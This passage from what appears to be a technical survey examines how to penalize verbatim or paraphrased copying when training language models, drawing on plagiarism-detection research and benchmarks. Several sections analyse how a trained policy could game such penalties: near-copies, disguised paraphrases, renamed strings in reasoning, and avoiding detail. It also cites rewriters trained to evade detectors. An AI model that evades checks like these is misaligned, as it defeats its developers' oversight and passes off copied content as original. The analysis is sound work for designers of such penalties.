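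*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a filter that looks for 25-character sequences that match a source. When it finds several in a row, each starting one character after the last, it joins them into one long quotation. Sixteen such matches, for example, make a quotation of 40 characters. The filter always finds verbatim quotations of at least 25 characters, and joining matches helps it recognize passages stitched together from short quotes. But a text that changes one character in every 25 contains no match, even though it is 96 percent identical to its source.

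Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how likely near-copies are when no filter is present. They gave models 50 tokens of a known text and counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. There are too many such continuations to add up all their probabilities, since even two substitutions allow more than a trillion variants. They therefore searched for the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of those that qualified, so the true probability is at least as high as their figure.

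For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the model Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent probability of writing the exact continuation, and at least a 72 percent probability of writing an exact or near-verbatim one. A ban on the exact text would remove the exact copies and raise the probability of every other output in proportion, so near-copies would rise from at least 57 percent of outputs to at least 67 percent.

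Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 1.42 percent had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reproduced verbatim by OLMo 2 32B. The share rose to 2.57 percent when near-copies counted. For the larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* met this threshold only when near-copies counted, more than a third of all the passages it could reproduce. For four in five of those 1,606, the search for an exact copy gave a probability of zero. The edits were typically tiny, such as a space after a dash. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 passages that met the threshold only with near-copies, so the gap between exact and approximate copying grew with model size.

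A policy can learn an evasion during training only if it produces one. Near-copies had an average probability of 8.6 percent across the 1,606 passages, so a group of 64 outputs for one passage would contain five or six near-copies on average. An exact-string penalty would miss all of them from the first update.

### Substitutes for overused phrases

Paech and colleagues wanted models to use new wording, so their results are better evidence of how well a ban can work than of what it fails to stop. They looked for words and phrases that models use far more often than people do. The most extreme was the name "Elara", which Google's Gemma 3 12B used about 85,000 times as often in stories as human writers did.

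Two methods have been used to suppress banned phrases. When a banned phrase appears, the first method returns to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and resumes generation from there. This removed every banned phrase but made generation 69 to 96 percent slower. The second method trains the model to prefer other tokens at the point where a banned phrase would begin, such as "Nadia" or "Freya" where it would have written "Elara". It removed 83 to 92 percent of the banned phrases from Gemma's output, and writing quality stayed within about 2 percent of the original.

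Paech and colleagues count the phrases that disappear but don't measure what replaces them. Both methods draw substitutes from the model's own likely alternatives, so banning one favourite name could create another. They note in a comment in their configuration file that extra rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first bans. In the settings they published for a list of 2,000 phrases, however, later rounds add nothing to the list. They found that the trained Gemma models' vocabulary was 95 to 101 percent as varied as before. This rules out a severe narrowing, but the measure would hardly change if one cliché had replaced another.

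For a storyteller, a ban on a name succeeds if the model uses a new one, even if that is the model's second most likely choice. The same 90 percent suppression would be of little use to the developer of the financial assistant if the model kept promising profits in other words. Skaf and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of substitution outside stories, with models replacing penalized strings in their reasoning.

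Sometimes a banned word has no good substitute. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model's next choice, "Mural", would be wrong. Their software can therefore lower a word's probability without forbidding it, so "tapestry" still appears when nothing else fits.

### When the banned text is worth nothing

Bans work much better on text that doesn't help with the task. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and gave a reward of −1 to any answer that was repetitive, too long or garbled. The penalty replaced the usual reward, so a correct answer full of repetition received a lower reward than a wrong answer in clean prose.

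Hou and colleagues used exact matching to find repeated word sequences, but their check also measured length, detected mixtures of languages and filtered text by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. They added the perplexity filter after noticing that the policy could write fluent text that made little sense.

Two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, one with the penalties and one without, were similar for the first 80 steps. By step 120, 16.3 percent of answers exceeded the length limit in the run without the penalties, compared with 1.6 percent in the other. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 76.4 percent without the penalties and 81.2 percent with them. The drop in overlong answers is weak evidence by itself because the penalties targeted length directly, but accuracy, a separate measure, also improved. The comparison switched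 all the penalties on or off together, so the search for repeated sequences may have contributed only a little.

A policy would gain little by evading this penalty. In the previous section's summarizer example, the difference in task reward favoured disguised copies over honest work by a factor of e², or about 7. Here, a garbled answer that evades the check is usually wrong and gets a task reward of 0, while a correct answer gets 1. With the same β, that difference favours the correct answer by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This number is only illustrative because Hou and colleagues used a modified KL term, but the difference still favours the correct answer in their setup.

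A ban on an exact string is weakest when a slightly altered version keeps the full reward and honest work earns less or is hard to produce. This comparison matters more than the banned text's own reward. In *SAGE*, an unchanged query earned a good score, but the policy could find rewrites that earned more, so training favored those over a copy with an added comma. A designer can test a ban before training by changing a few characters or words in some banned outputs and scoring them again. If the altered outputs still earn more than honest ones, the ban will probably push the policy toward such alterations.

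## Measures of shared word sequences

An exact-string check treats a copy with one changed word the same as new text. Overlap measures are harder to evade with small edits because they count the word sequences two texts share. The designer must choose how long a shared sequence has to be to count, and that choice largely determines which evasions the measure misses.

### Containment, Jaccard overlap and the longest common subsequence

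Let G(y) be the set of distinct n-grams in the output and G(x) the set in the source. Two common measures are:

containment = |G(y) ∩ G(x)| / |G(y)|

Jaccard overlap = |G(y) ∩ G(x)| / |G(y) ∪ G(x)|

Containment and Jaccard overlap both start from the number of n-grams that the source and the output share. Containment divides this number by the number of n-grams in the output, which gives the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the source. Jaccard overlap divides it by the number of n-grams that occur in either text, so it reaches 1 only when both texts contain the same n-grams.

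Suppose a policy copies 40 consecutive words from a 1,000-word article in which no three-word sequence repeats. All 38 of the output's three-word sequences occur in the article, so containment is 1, but Jaccard overlap is 38/998, or about 0.04. Containment is therefore the better choice for a summarizer, whose output is much shorter than its source. Jaccard overlap suits texts of similar length, such as a search query and its rewrite.

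Both measures appear in Potthast, Hagen and colleagues (2014), *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, where the organizers used them to decide whether a web page found by a detector was close enough to the true source. The thresholds were 0.8 for three-word sequences, 0.5 for five-word sequences and 0 for eight-word sequences, so a single shared eight-word sequence was enough to pass the last threshold.

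The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "The old bridge closed in March" and "The bridge closed again in March" share the subsequence "The bridge closed in March", which is five of the six words in each. ROUGE-L, a score used in summarization research, is based on the length of this subsequence. Because gaps are allowed, replacing a word shortens the subsequence by only that word, but reordering can shorten it much more. If a policy copies a 40-word passage but swaps its two halves, the longest common subsequence drops to 20 words, while 36 of the 38 three-word sequences stay intact.

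Any of these measures can serve as C in the reward formula, either directly or through a threshold. With λ = 0.5, an output with a containment of 0.66 loses 0.33 if C is the containment itself, and nothing if C is zero below a threshold of 0.8. When C is the measure itself, the deduction shrinks with every match the policy breaks, so training can move from copying to disguise in small steps.

A policy can also lower the share of matching sequences without changing the copied text. If it adds 160 words of its own to the 40 copied ones, three-word containment falls from 1 to 0.19. A designer can prevent this by penalizing the number of matching sequences instead of their share, but like other per-match penalties, this favours short outputs.

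### Forty words with five replaced

If a 40-word passage has no repeated words, replacing every eighth word with one that doesn't occur in the passage keeps 35 of the 40 words, in five runs of seven. Each run contains 8 − n sequences of length n, so 5 × (8 − n) of the original sequences remain.

| Sequence length | Sequences in the passage | Left after five replacements | Containment | Jaccard overlap | Fewest replacements that leave no match |
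|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 40 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 40 |
| 3 words | 38 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 13 |
| 5 words | 36 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 8 |
| 7 words | 34 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 8 words | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If a policy replaces every eighth word of a 40-word passage, a check for shared eight-word sequences finds nothing, because each of the 33 sequences contains a replaced word. A check for shared three-word sequences still finds about two thirds of the passage's three-word sequences. To avoid those matches too, the policy has to replace every third word, which still leaves 27 of the 40 words unchanged.

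Matching short sequences catches light edits, but honest writers use many of the same sequences. "On the other hand" contains two three-word sequences. An honest summary of a report by the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees has to repeat the office's name, which contains two five-word sequences. A penalty on these matches pushes the policy to avoid ordinary phrases or rename things that have only one proper name.

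The problem grows with the amount of text in the comparison. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compared stories, poems and speeches by several language models with the Pile, a very large text collection. Between 92 and 99 percent of the outputs' 5-grams appeared in the Pile, compared with 1 to 23 percent of their 11-grams. A penalty on shared 5-grams might work when outputs are compared with a single source document, but with a collection this large it would flag almost everything. One remedy is to ignore sequences that appear in many documents by unrelated authors, since those are probably stock phrases.

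### Winnowing

Comparing every output with a large collection is expensive if the program has to store every sequence. Document fingerprinting reduces the cost by storing only a small selection. The method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) describe in *Winnowing* makes this selection in a way that guarantees it will find long matches. It uses sequences of characters rather than words:

1. Remove spaces and punctuation, and convert capitals to lower case.
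2. List every sequence of k consecutive characters.
3. Turn each sequence into a number, called a hash, with a fixed formula. Identical sequences always get the same number, and different ones almost never do.
4. Look at each group of w consecutive hashes and keep the smallest. If several tie, keep the one furthest to the right.
5. Store the hashes kept in this way as the document's fingerprints, and look for fingerprints that two documents share.

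In their example, a line of song lyrics has 21 letters and therefore 17 five-letter sequences. With w = 4, winnowing keeps five of the 17 hashes.

The guarantee covers every match of at least t = w + k − 1 characters, which is 8 in the example. A shared passage of that length contains w consecutive sequences, so the same group of w hashes occurs in both documents. The choice of the smallest hash depends only on the group's contents, so both documents keep the same fingerprint from it, wherever the passage appears. Matches shorter than k characters count only in the rare case that different sequences get the same hash.

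An older method, which kept only hashes divisible by some number p, had no such guarantee. Schleimer and colleagues tested both methods on 500,000 web pages with k = 50 and w = 100. Each kept about 2 percent of the hashes, but the older method left one stretch of almost 30,000 characters with no fingerprint. With these settings, winnowing's guarantee covers any stretch of at least 149 characters, or about 30 words of English without spaces.

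The text penalty C could be the share of an output's fingerprints that also appear in the stored collection. Whether winnowing finds a match of between k and t characters depends on the hashes, which have no obvious relation to the wording, so a policy would struggle to find a general rule for evading detection in that range. Winnowing always misses matches shorter than k characters. With k = 50, replacing roughly one word in ten is enough to keep every match below that length.

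Schleimer and colleagues recommend choosing k just large enough to exclude common idioms. In their experience, a sharp threshold separates coincidental matches from interesting ones. Much of that experience comes from MOSS, a service that checks students' programming assignments for copying.

### Competition scores by type of disguise

Potthast and colleagues compared 29 detectors from the 2012 to 2014 competitions on the same test set. Each detector received pairs of documents and had to mark the reused passages. Some passages were verbatim copies. A program had altered others, either by randomly changing the words and their order or by back-translation, which the organizers call cyclic translation. The rest were summaries.

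The main score, plagdet, combines precision and recall with a measure of how neatly the detector marks each case:

plagdet = F₁ / log₂(1 + granularity)

F₁ is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. Granularity is the average number of separate detections for each case found. If a detector marks every case once, granularity is 1, the logarithm is 1, and plagdet equals F₁. Marking every case in three pieces halves the score. The organizers' baseline had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.09 on cyclic translation, for an F₁ of 0.16. It also split the cases it found into 1.87 pieces on average, which lowered its plagdet to 0.11.

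| Detector | Verbatim | Randomly altered | Cyclic translation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Alvi: exact sequences of 20 characters | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Sanchez-Perez: sentences with similar words | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Glinos: single words, aligned in order | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The four detectors performed almost equally on verbatim copies. The baseline's recall fell from almost 100 percent on those copies to 4 percent on randomly altered passages, but its precision stayed at 89 percent or higher throughout, so checking only whether its flags were correct would not reveal the drop in recall. The detectors that matched single words or compared whole sentences did much better on disguised passages. Alvi's exact matching fell in between, perhaps because the program joined matches less than 200 characters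 apart and so needed only a few intact fragments to recover a passage.

The randomly altered passages are of little use to a reward designer, because shuffling words produces poor text, which a task reward for quality would discourage. Cyclic translation is closer to what a policy might produce, and the best detectors caught most of it. However, recall for word-sequence matching fell sharply in the 2025 competition, where language models wrote the paraphrases.

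Summaries were the hardest for nearly every detector to catch, since they leave out most of the source's words. Missing them is a failure for a plagiarism detector, but it may be what the designer wants from a copying penalty on a summarizer, because the policy is supposed to produce faithful summaries.

The organizers warn that the test set had been public since the previous year, so some teams may have tuned their programs on it. They built a new set with only verbatim and randomly altered passages. Sanchez-Perez's detector still scored 0.89 on it, which suggests that prior access doesn't explain its results on those two types. The organizers had no such control for translated or summarized passages.

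### Which paraphrases are hardest to detect

Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues (2013), in *Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing*, studied 847 passages of at most 50 words that online workers had reworded for the 2010 competition. They labelled every change with one of 20 types. Swapping a word or phrase for another with about the same meaning made up 46 percent of the changes, or six per passage. Additions and deletions came second with 13 percent. The same two types were the most common in about 150 cases of real plagiarism and newspaper reuse, so the workers' habits were not just a product of the assignment.

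The detector with the best overall score in 2010 matched five-word sequences after sorting the words in each alphabetically, so that small changes in word order didn't matter. Its recall was 69 percent on the whole competition, 18 percent on all the human paraphrases and 2 percent on the short human paraphrases, where no detector exceeded 13 percent. Length explains part of the drop, since short passages are harder to detect however they are disguised.

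To find out which changes mattered most, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues sorted the passages into six groups by their mixture of changes. They left out word substitution when sorting because it was common throughout the passages.

| What stands out in the group | Changes per passage | Best recall of any detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments left identical | 7.7 | 40% |
| Changes of spelling and format | 13.8 | 20% |
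| Changes of order | 14.3 | 17% |
| Additions and deletions | 14.1 | 12% |
| Expanded or contracted phrases | 14.1 | 10% |
| Meaning expressed in a different structure | 13.5 | 8% |

In the last group, writers had expressed the same meaning in different words, with no one-to-one match between the old and new phrases. For example, "The scenery was altogether more tropical" became "which added to the tropical appearance". This group was the hardest to detect even though it had slightly fewer changes per passage than the four groups above it, so the kind of change seems to matter as well as the number. This is only a correlation, because these restructurings made up just a tenth of the group's changes and the passages may have differed in other ways.

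The detector with the highest recall on the short paraphrases, 13 percent, compared single words after removing very common ones and reducing the rest to their stems. Another detector, which matched sequences of 16 characters, found only 3 percent. Over the whole competition, though, the single-word detector's precision was 18 percent, compared with 91 percent for the other. As in the 40-word example, shorter units find more disguised copies but produce many more false positives. In a reward function, 18 percent precision would mean that most deductions fell on text the policy hadn't copied.

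### Summarizers and the reward for new sequences

A penalty on overlap matters most when copying earns a high task reward, as it did in early work on training from human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and online posts. Human labelers picked the best of four summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. After 60,000 comparisons, the policies had become what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings.

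The reward contained no text penalty, and labelers were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some labelers may have looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The labelers preferred the policies' summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Their preference over the human summaries is weak evidence of quality, because the policies were trained on the same labelers' judgments and could exploit their shortcuts, but it does show how much reward an overlap penalty would have to outweigh.

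A year earlier, *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* had tried to reduce copying by paying for new wording. Human-written summaries in its news dataset were about 70 percent novel when measured in three-word sequences, while one widely used summarizer reached 6 percent. The reward for a summary was

0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × (share of novel three-word sequences) × (summary length / reference length)

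ROUGE-L here measures overlap with a human-written reference summary, so the first term rewards the policy for matching the reference's content, while the second rewards it for departing from the article's wording. The length ratio prevents the policy from earning a high novelty score with a few unusual words. As a result, a longer summary with the same share of novel sequences also receives a higher reward.

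Adding the novelty term to a model trained on ROUGE-L alone raised the share of novel three-word sequences from 24 to 40 percent. The share of novel single words rose only from 2.2 to 3.2 percent, compared with about 14 percent in human summaries. The policy was therefore mostly making new sequences out of the article's own words, which fits a reward that counted three-word sequences. Deleting one word from a copied sentence is enough to create two new ones.

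Some new sequences are errors. In the paper's sample summary, a police officer "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital", where a missing word or two makes the sequence both new and ungrammatical. Two of the summary's sentences also begin with the label "new:", which creates new sequences without rephrasing anything. The researchers showed the measure's weakness with a baseline that inserted occasional random words into finished summaries. This raised three-word novelty from 25.4 to 26.5 percent and lowered the overlap with the references only slightly.

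Human evaluators nevertheless rated the trained model's summaries about as highly as those of the best systems at the time. The policy did not fill its summaries with noise, probably because the ROUGE-L term had nine times the weight of the other term. But neither term measured whether a summary was true. If copying is an easy way to be accurate, as Ziegler and colleagues suggest, a reward for avoiding copying needs a separate test of accuracy.

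### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

In the *ParaPO* experiments, Chen and colleagues wanted models to stop reciting their training data, and they trained on paraphrases directly:

1. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and had it continue each for 32 tokens.
2. They kept the 16,000 passages whose continuations came closest to the original, as measured by the longest common subsequence.
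3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, reworded each passage, with instructions to keep the meaning and the approximate length.
4. They trained the original model with Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to the memorized passage.

The model doesn't write outputs for a check to score, so it can't search for cases the check misses. The experiment shows what happens when training aims at paraphrase, which an overlap penalty also tends to encourage. It can't show whether a policy would discover paraphrasing by itself.

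| Measure for Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages largely reproduced | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| Book passages largely reproduced | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| 11-grams in creative writing that occur in the Pile | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Famous texts recalled on request | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Score on a mathematics test | 58.0 | 53.5 |

A passage counts as largely reproduced if the longest common subsequence covers more than half of it. The training passages all came from the web, so the large drop for books suggests the model learned a general habit. Using memorized passages was important, because the figure for books fell only to 12.6 percent when the researchers used random passages instead.

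The largest drawback was that a model that avoids verbatim text also fails when a user asks for the opening of a famous book. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in Tulu 3, an instruction-trained model based on Llama, by adding "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to the training prompts, reversing the preference for "Yes", and mixing in ordinary preference data. With "Yes", the model recalled 27.5 percent of the famous texts, compared with 28.0 percent before. With "No", the share of web passages it reproduced fell from 19.9 to 7.6 percent, but its score on one test of following instructions fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

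In stories by an earlier version of Tulu 3, the share of 11-grams found in the Pile fell from 19.8 to 7.3 percent, while the share of 5-grams hardly changed, going from 98.5 to 98.2 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to depart from a memorized text after reproducing a long stretch of it. The figures are consistent with that, but the Pile is so large that it would contain a high share of the 5-grams even in original writing.

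A test of copying that doesn't depend on wording gives better evidence. Tulu 3 wrote stories from prompts based on existing books, and the researchers counted the events and characters that also appeared in the originals. With the method, the share of stories with more than four matching events fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percent, but the share with more than two matching characters rose from 5.9 to 6.4 percent. The researchers conclude that the method has a limited effect on this kind of copying.

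The training data never discouraged paraphrasing a source. In one pair, the rejected passage asks whether all users must apply a fix or delete a file manually, and the preferred passage asks the same thing in different words. This data suits a developer who only wants to prevent verbatim quotation. But if the goal is to stop the model from reusing a source's content, every preferred answer in the training set is a reworded copy, and a lower overlap score may just mean that the model has learned to write more of them.

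## Comparing meaning across paraphrase and translation

Overlap measures miss a copy whose wording differs enough from the source, even if it repeats every point in order. An embedding check compares meaning instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A good embedding check finds most paraphrases that share few words with their source, but it also tends to flag honest writing on the same topic.

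### How an embedding check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. A program splits the source and the output into passages, usually sentences or paragraphs.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between every output passage and every source passage, and keeps the highest value for each output passage.
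4. If that value is above a threshold, the program flags the passage.

For two embeddings a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

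Embedding models learn what counts as similar from pairs of texts, typically a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. Training raises the cosine similarity of these pairs and lowers it for unrelated texts. Because each model learns from different pairs, a similarity threshold that works for one may not work for another. Developers usually choose the threshold by testing it on texts labelled as copies or originals.

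In a text penalty, C can be the share of passages flagged or the highest cosine similarity. Passage length matters because an embedding blends everything in a passage. One copied sentence changes a long paragraph's embedding only a little, so a policy might hide copied content by mixing it with other material. Comparing single sentences makes this harder but takes many more comparisons.

### Paraphrased paragraphs at PAN 2025

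PAN, the workshop series that runs the plagiarism competitions, compared embedding checks with word matching in 2025. Greiner-Petter and colleagues paired each of 100,000 arXiv papers with the paper closest to it in meaning. In 75 percent of the pairs, they replaced some paragraphs of the second paper with reworded paragraphs from the first. In another 20 percent, a language model reworded some of the second paper's own paragraphs, so the text was machine-written but not copied. They left the remaining 5 percent unchanged.

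Three models did the rewording: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral with 7 billion. They worked from prompts of three strengths:

- For 60 percent of the paragraphs, the prompt simply asked for a paraphrase for a professional audience.
- For 30 percent, it asked for new sentence structures and as little shared wording as possible.
- For 10 percent, it asked for a complete rephrasing and supplied the preceding paragraph, so that the new text would fit in.

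Four teams entered, and the organizers added four baselines. Three compared paragraph embeddings from Llama 3.3, Qwen2 and Linq-Embed-Mistral (Linq), a text-search model. The fourth was a 2012 program that looks for shared word sequences. The organizers also ran the detectors on PAN12, an older competition dataset. The table shows micro-averaged scores, in which long passages count for more.

| Detector | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, PAN12 | Precision, PAN12 |
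|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shared word sequences | 8% | 59% | 35% | 99% |
| Baseline: Linq embeddings | 82% | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| Baseline: Qwen2 embeddings | 57% | 32% | 49% | 4% |
| Baseline: Llama embeddings | 36% | 23% | 34% | 5% |
| Yukino: averaged word embeddings | 50% | 48% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Foshan University: sentence embeddings | 57% | 33% | 3% | 3% |
| Chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui: several sentence scores | 38% | 67% | 1% | 22% |
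| Jrluo: shared words, then a classifier | 12% | 53% | 10% | 98% |

Word matching found 8 percent of the copied text, while Linq found ten times as much with almost the same precision. But 42 percent of what Linq flagged was not plagiarized. Linq was the only detector to exceed 0.6 on plagdet, the competition's combined score, but most entries in 2014 scored above 0.8. The organizers can't tell whether the new task was harder or the detectors were too simple.

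Most of the embedding methods did badly on the older PAN12 data. The organizers had set their baselines' thresholds on the 2025 training pairs, and they say that splitting by paragraph was the wrong choice for PAN12. Linq reported each PAN12 case in about eight pieces, but it still found more of the copied text than word matching did, so embeddings may still be useful on such data. The drop does show that a check's settings may fail on a different kind of text, so a threshold may stop working as a policy's outputs change during training.

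Nearly every detector had its highest recall on paraphrases from the simplest of the three prompts and its lowest on those from the prompt that supplied context. Mistral's paraphrases were also easier for most detectors to identify, possibly because it was the smallest model and paraphrased less well. Since the simplest prompt produced 60 percent of the paragraphs, average recall is probably higher than it would be against a capable policy that rewrites thoroughly.

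People struggle with machine paraphrases too. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Wahle and colleagues in which human judges tried to tell GPT-3's paraphrases from original texts. They were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the best program reached a macro-F1 of about 66 percent. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) reports that models trained on specific types of paraphrase now detect plagiarism better than people do. The models' accuracy is 89.6 percent on cases from Wikipedia, compared with 78.4 percent for people, but only 66.5 percent on scientific papers, where people reach 55.7 percent.

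A developer might use one embedding model in the reward and a second to test whether the policy has learned to evade the first. This test may not be fully independent. In the related field of AI-text detection, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found in *StealthRL* that rewriters trained against some detectors also lower scores on detectors not used in training.

### Honest text on the same topic

The organizers measured false alarms using paragraphs that a model had reworded without copying. The teams' detectors flagged these paragraphs less often than plagiarized ones. The Qwen2 baseline flagged them more often, and the Llama baseline flagged them about twice as often.

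Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to how they built the dataset. They paired papers that were close in meaning, so an honest paragraph in one paper usually had a similar paragraph in the other. Two papers on training image classifiers, for example, will both describe their data, network and learning rate. Embeddings from Llama and Qwen2 apparently didn't separate this general similarity from reuse. That would explain why honest paragraphs triggered as many flags as plagiarized ones, but it doesn't explain why the honest paragraphs triggered more.

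In a reward function, such false alarms can train a policy to avoid the topic. Suppose a summarizer produces the three outputs below, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8.

| Output | Task reward | Highest cosine | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised copy | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| Honest, detailed summary | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| Vague summary | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

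The average reward is 0.4. Under GRPO, the advantages are about +1.2 for the vague summary, 0 for the copy and −1.2 for the honest summary. The policy learns to leave out details because they make a summary resemble its source.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 would penalize only the copy in this example, but the policy could then reword the copy until its cosine similarity fell below 0.9. A threshold works only if honest outputs score lower than even the best-disguised copies. For a summarizer, there may be no such threshold, because a good summary should preserve the source's meaning. An embedding penalty makes more sense when the output should not contain the source's content, such as an original story or new exam questions.

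### Whole papers written from several sources at PAN 2026

*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 task unrealistic. Plagiarists rarely start with someone's finished paper and swap in paragraphs from another. The overview also reports that simple embedding comparisons found the replaced paragraphs relatively easily. For 2026, the organizers had language models write entire papers from two to four related sources, and detectors had to find those sources in a large collection.

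Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, describe how the main dataset came about:

1. A model merged the abstracts of two papers.
2. It shortened the result to about a third of its length and made it read like one coherent study.
3. It wrote a full paper from the new abstract and the text of both sources, with instructions to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks.
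4. If there was a third source, the model merged the generated paper with it in the same way, and then did the same with any fourth.

Four models produced 898 usable papers. The organizers discarded the shortest, had two other language models score the rest, and used a third model to select 50 papers from each of the original four. The scoring favoured papers that still contained clues to their sources, so the final 200 are easier to trace than unselected papers would be.

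A detector returned a ranked list of likely sources for each paper, and the main score was nDCG@10. It rewards a list for placing true sources near the top:

DCG@10 = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The sum runs over the first ten places. The grade relᵢ is 0 if the document in place i is not a source. Sources are graded 1, 2 or 3, with higher grades for those merged later, which contributed more. Dividing the sum by the score of a perfect list gives nDCG@10. For a paper with three sources graded 2, 1 and 1, a perfect list scores 3 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 4.13. A detector that ranks the main source first and misses the other two gets 3 / 4.13, or 0.73.

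The organizers' strongest baseline was BM25, a standard formula in search engines. It scores a document by the query words the document contains. Rarer words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula adjusts for the document's length. In a collection of 100,000 papers, a word that occurs in 10 of them has a weight of about 9.2, compared with 0.7 for a word that occurs in half.

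| Method | Main dataset | Single-prompt dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole paper | 0.553 | 0.477 |
| Linq embeddings, whole paper | 0.391 | 0.450 |
| Matching numbers | 0.184 | 0.065 |
| FosuAI: BM25, paragraph by paragraph | 0.626 | 0.699 |
| ENGsTF: E5 embeddings | 0.385 | 0.443 |
| ENGsTF: E5 embeddings and BM25 | 0.585 | 0.690 |
| JLP: BM25 and embeddings, sentence by sentence | 0.799 | Not tested |

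BM25 did so well because rewriting leaves technical terms intact. A model can replace "we show" with "our results indicate", but renaming a "superconducting qubit" would confuse the reader or introduce an error. These terms are rare across the collection, so BM25 gives them high weights, and a long paper contains many of them. The organizers had noticed that models also rarely change numbers, but matching numbers alone did poorly.

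The comparison between BM25 and Linq is weaker evidence about matching by words versus meaning than it appears, because the Linq baseline represented each paper with a single embedding, which blends the traces of several sources. When Guo and colleagues used the same model to compare sentences of the generated paper with short sections of the possible sources, its score rose to 0.743, higher than any BM25 run. The score of another embedding model, BGE-M3, rose from 0.448 to 0.624 when they split the generated papers into sentences. The winning team, JLP, also worked sentence by sentence, combined evidence from wording and meaning, and found 85 percent of the sources in its top ten results.

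For the single-prompt dataset, the organizers gave one model three full papers and asked for a new one, with guidance only on length. They removed faulty outputs but didn't select for traceable sources. BM25's lead over Linq shrank from 0.16 to 0.03, which suggests that selecting for traceable sources in the first dataset had favoured word matching. This is only weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in their generators and numbers of sources. The organizers consider the second dataset more realistic but kept it out of the main ranking because they couldn't tell whether every paper still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism.

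### Why a likely source doesn't prove reuse

Every paper the detectors had to trace in 2026 was synthetic plagiarism, so the results include no false-alarm rate for honest papers. A source search returns a ranked list for any paper, and the top result for an honest one will be an earlier paper on the same topic that uses the same technical terms.

One generated paper in the main dataset discussed digital health tools and mental well-being, while its two supposed sources covered AI-generated video and image recognition. No detector found either source. The organizers concluded that the model had invented the entire paper, so the detectors were arguably right not to link it to those sources.

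In most reward functions, the source is in the prompt, so the penalty only has to determine whether the output reuses it. Guo and colleagues tested methods for doing this on 6,791 pairs of papers from PAN 2025, of which 4,777 contained reuse. For each method, they chose the threshold that gave the best F₁ on training pairs.

| Method | Reuse pairs flagged | Other pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character sequences | 96% | 39% |
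| BM25 | 95% | 76% |
| Linq cosine | 95% | 66% |
| Guo and colleagues' method, with Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 20% |

The false-alarm rates are high partly because 70 percent of the pairs contained reuse, which makes flagging almost everything a good strategy for F₁. Flagging every pair would score 0.83, and Linq scored 0.85. Small language models that judged the pairs directly flagged nearly all of them. Word matching looks much better here than in the competition because a few shared fragments are enough to flag a pair, whereas the competition required detectors to mark the copied text.

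The method that Guo and colleagues propose measures how much a source helps a language model predict the suspicious text. If P is the text and S the source, the gain is

D = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

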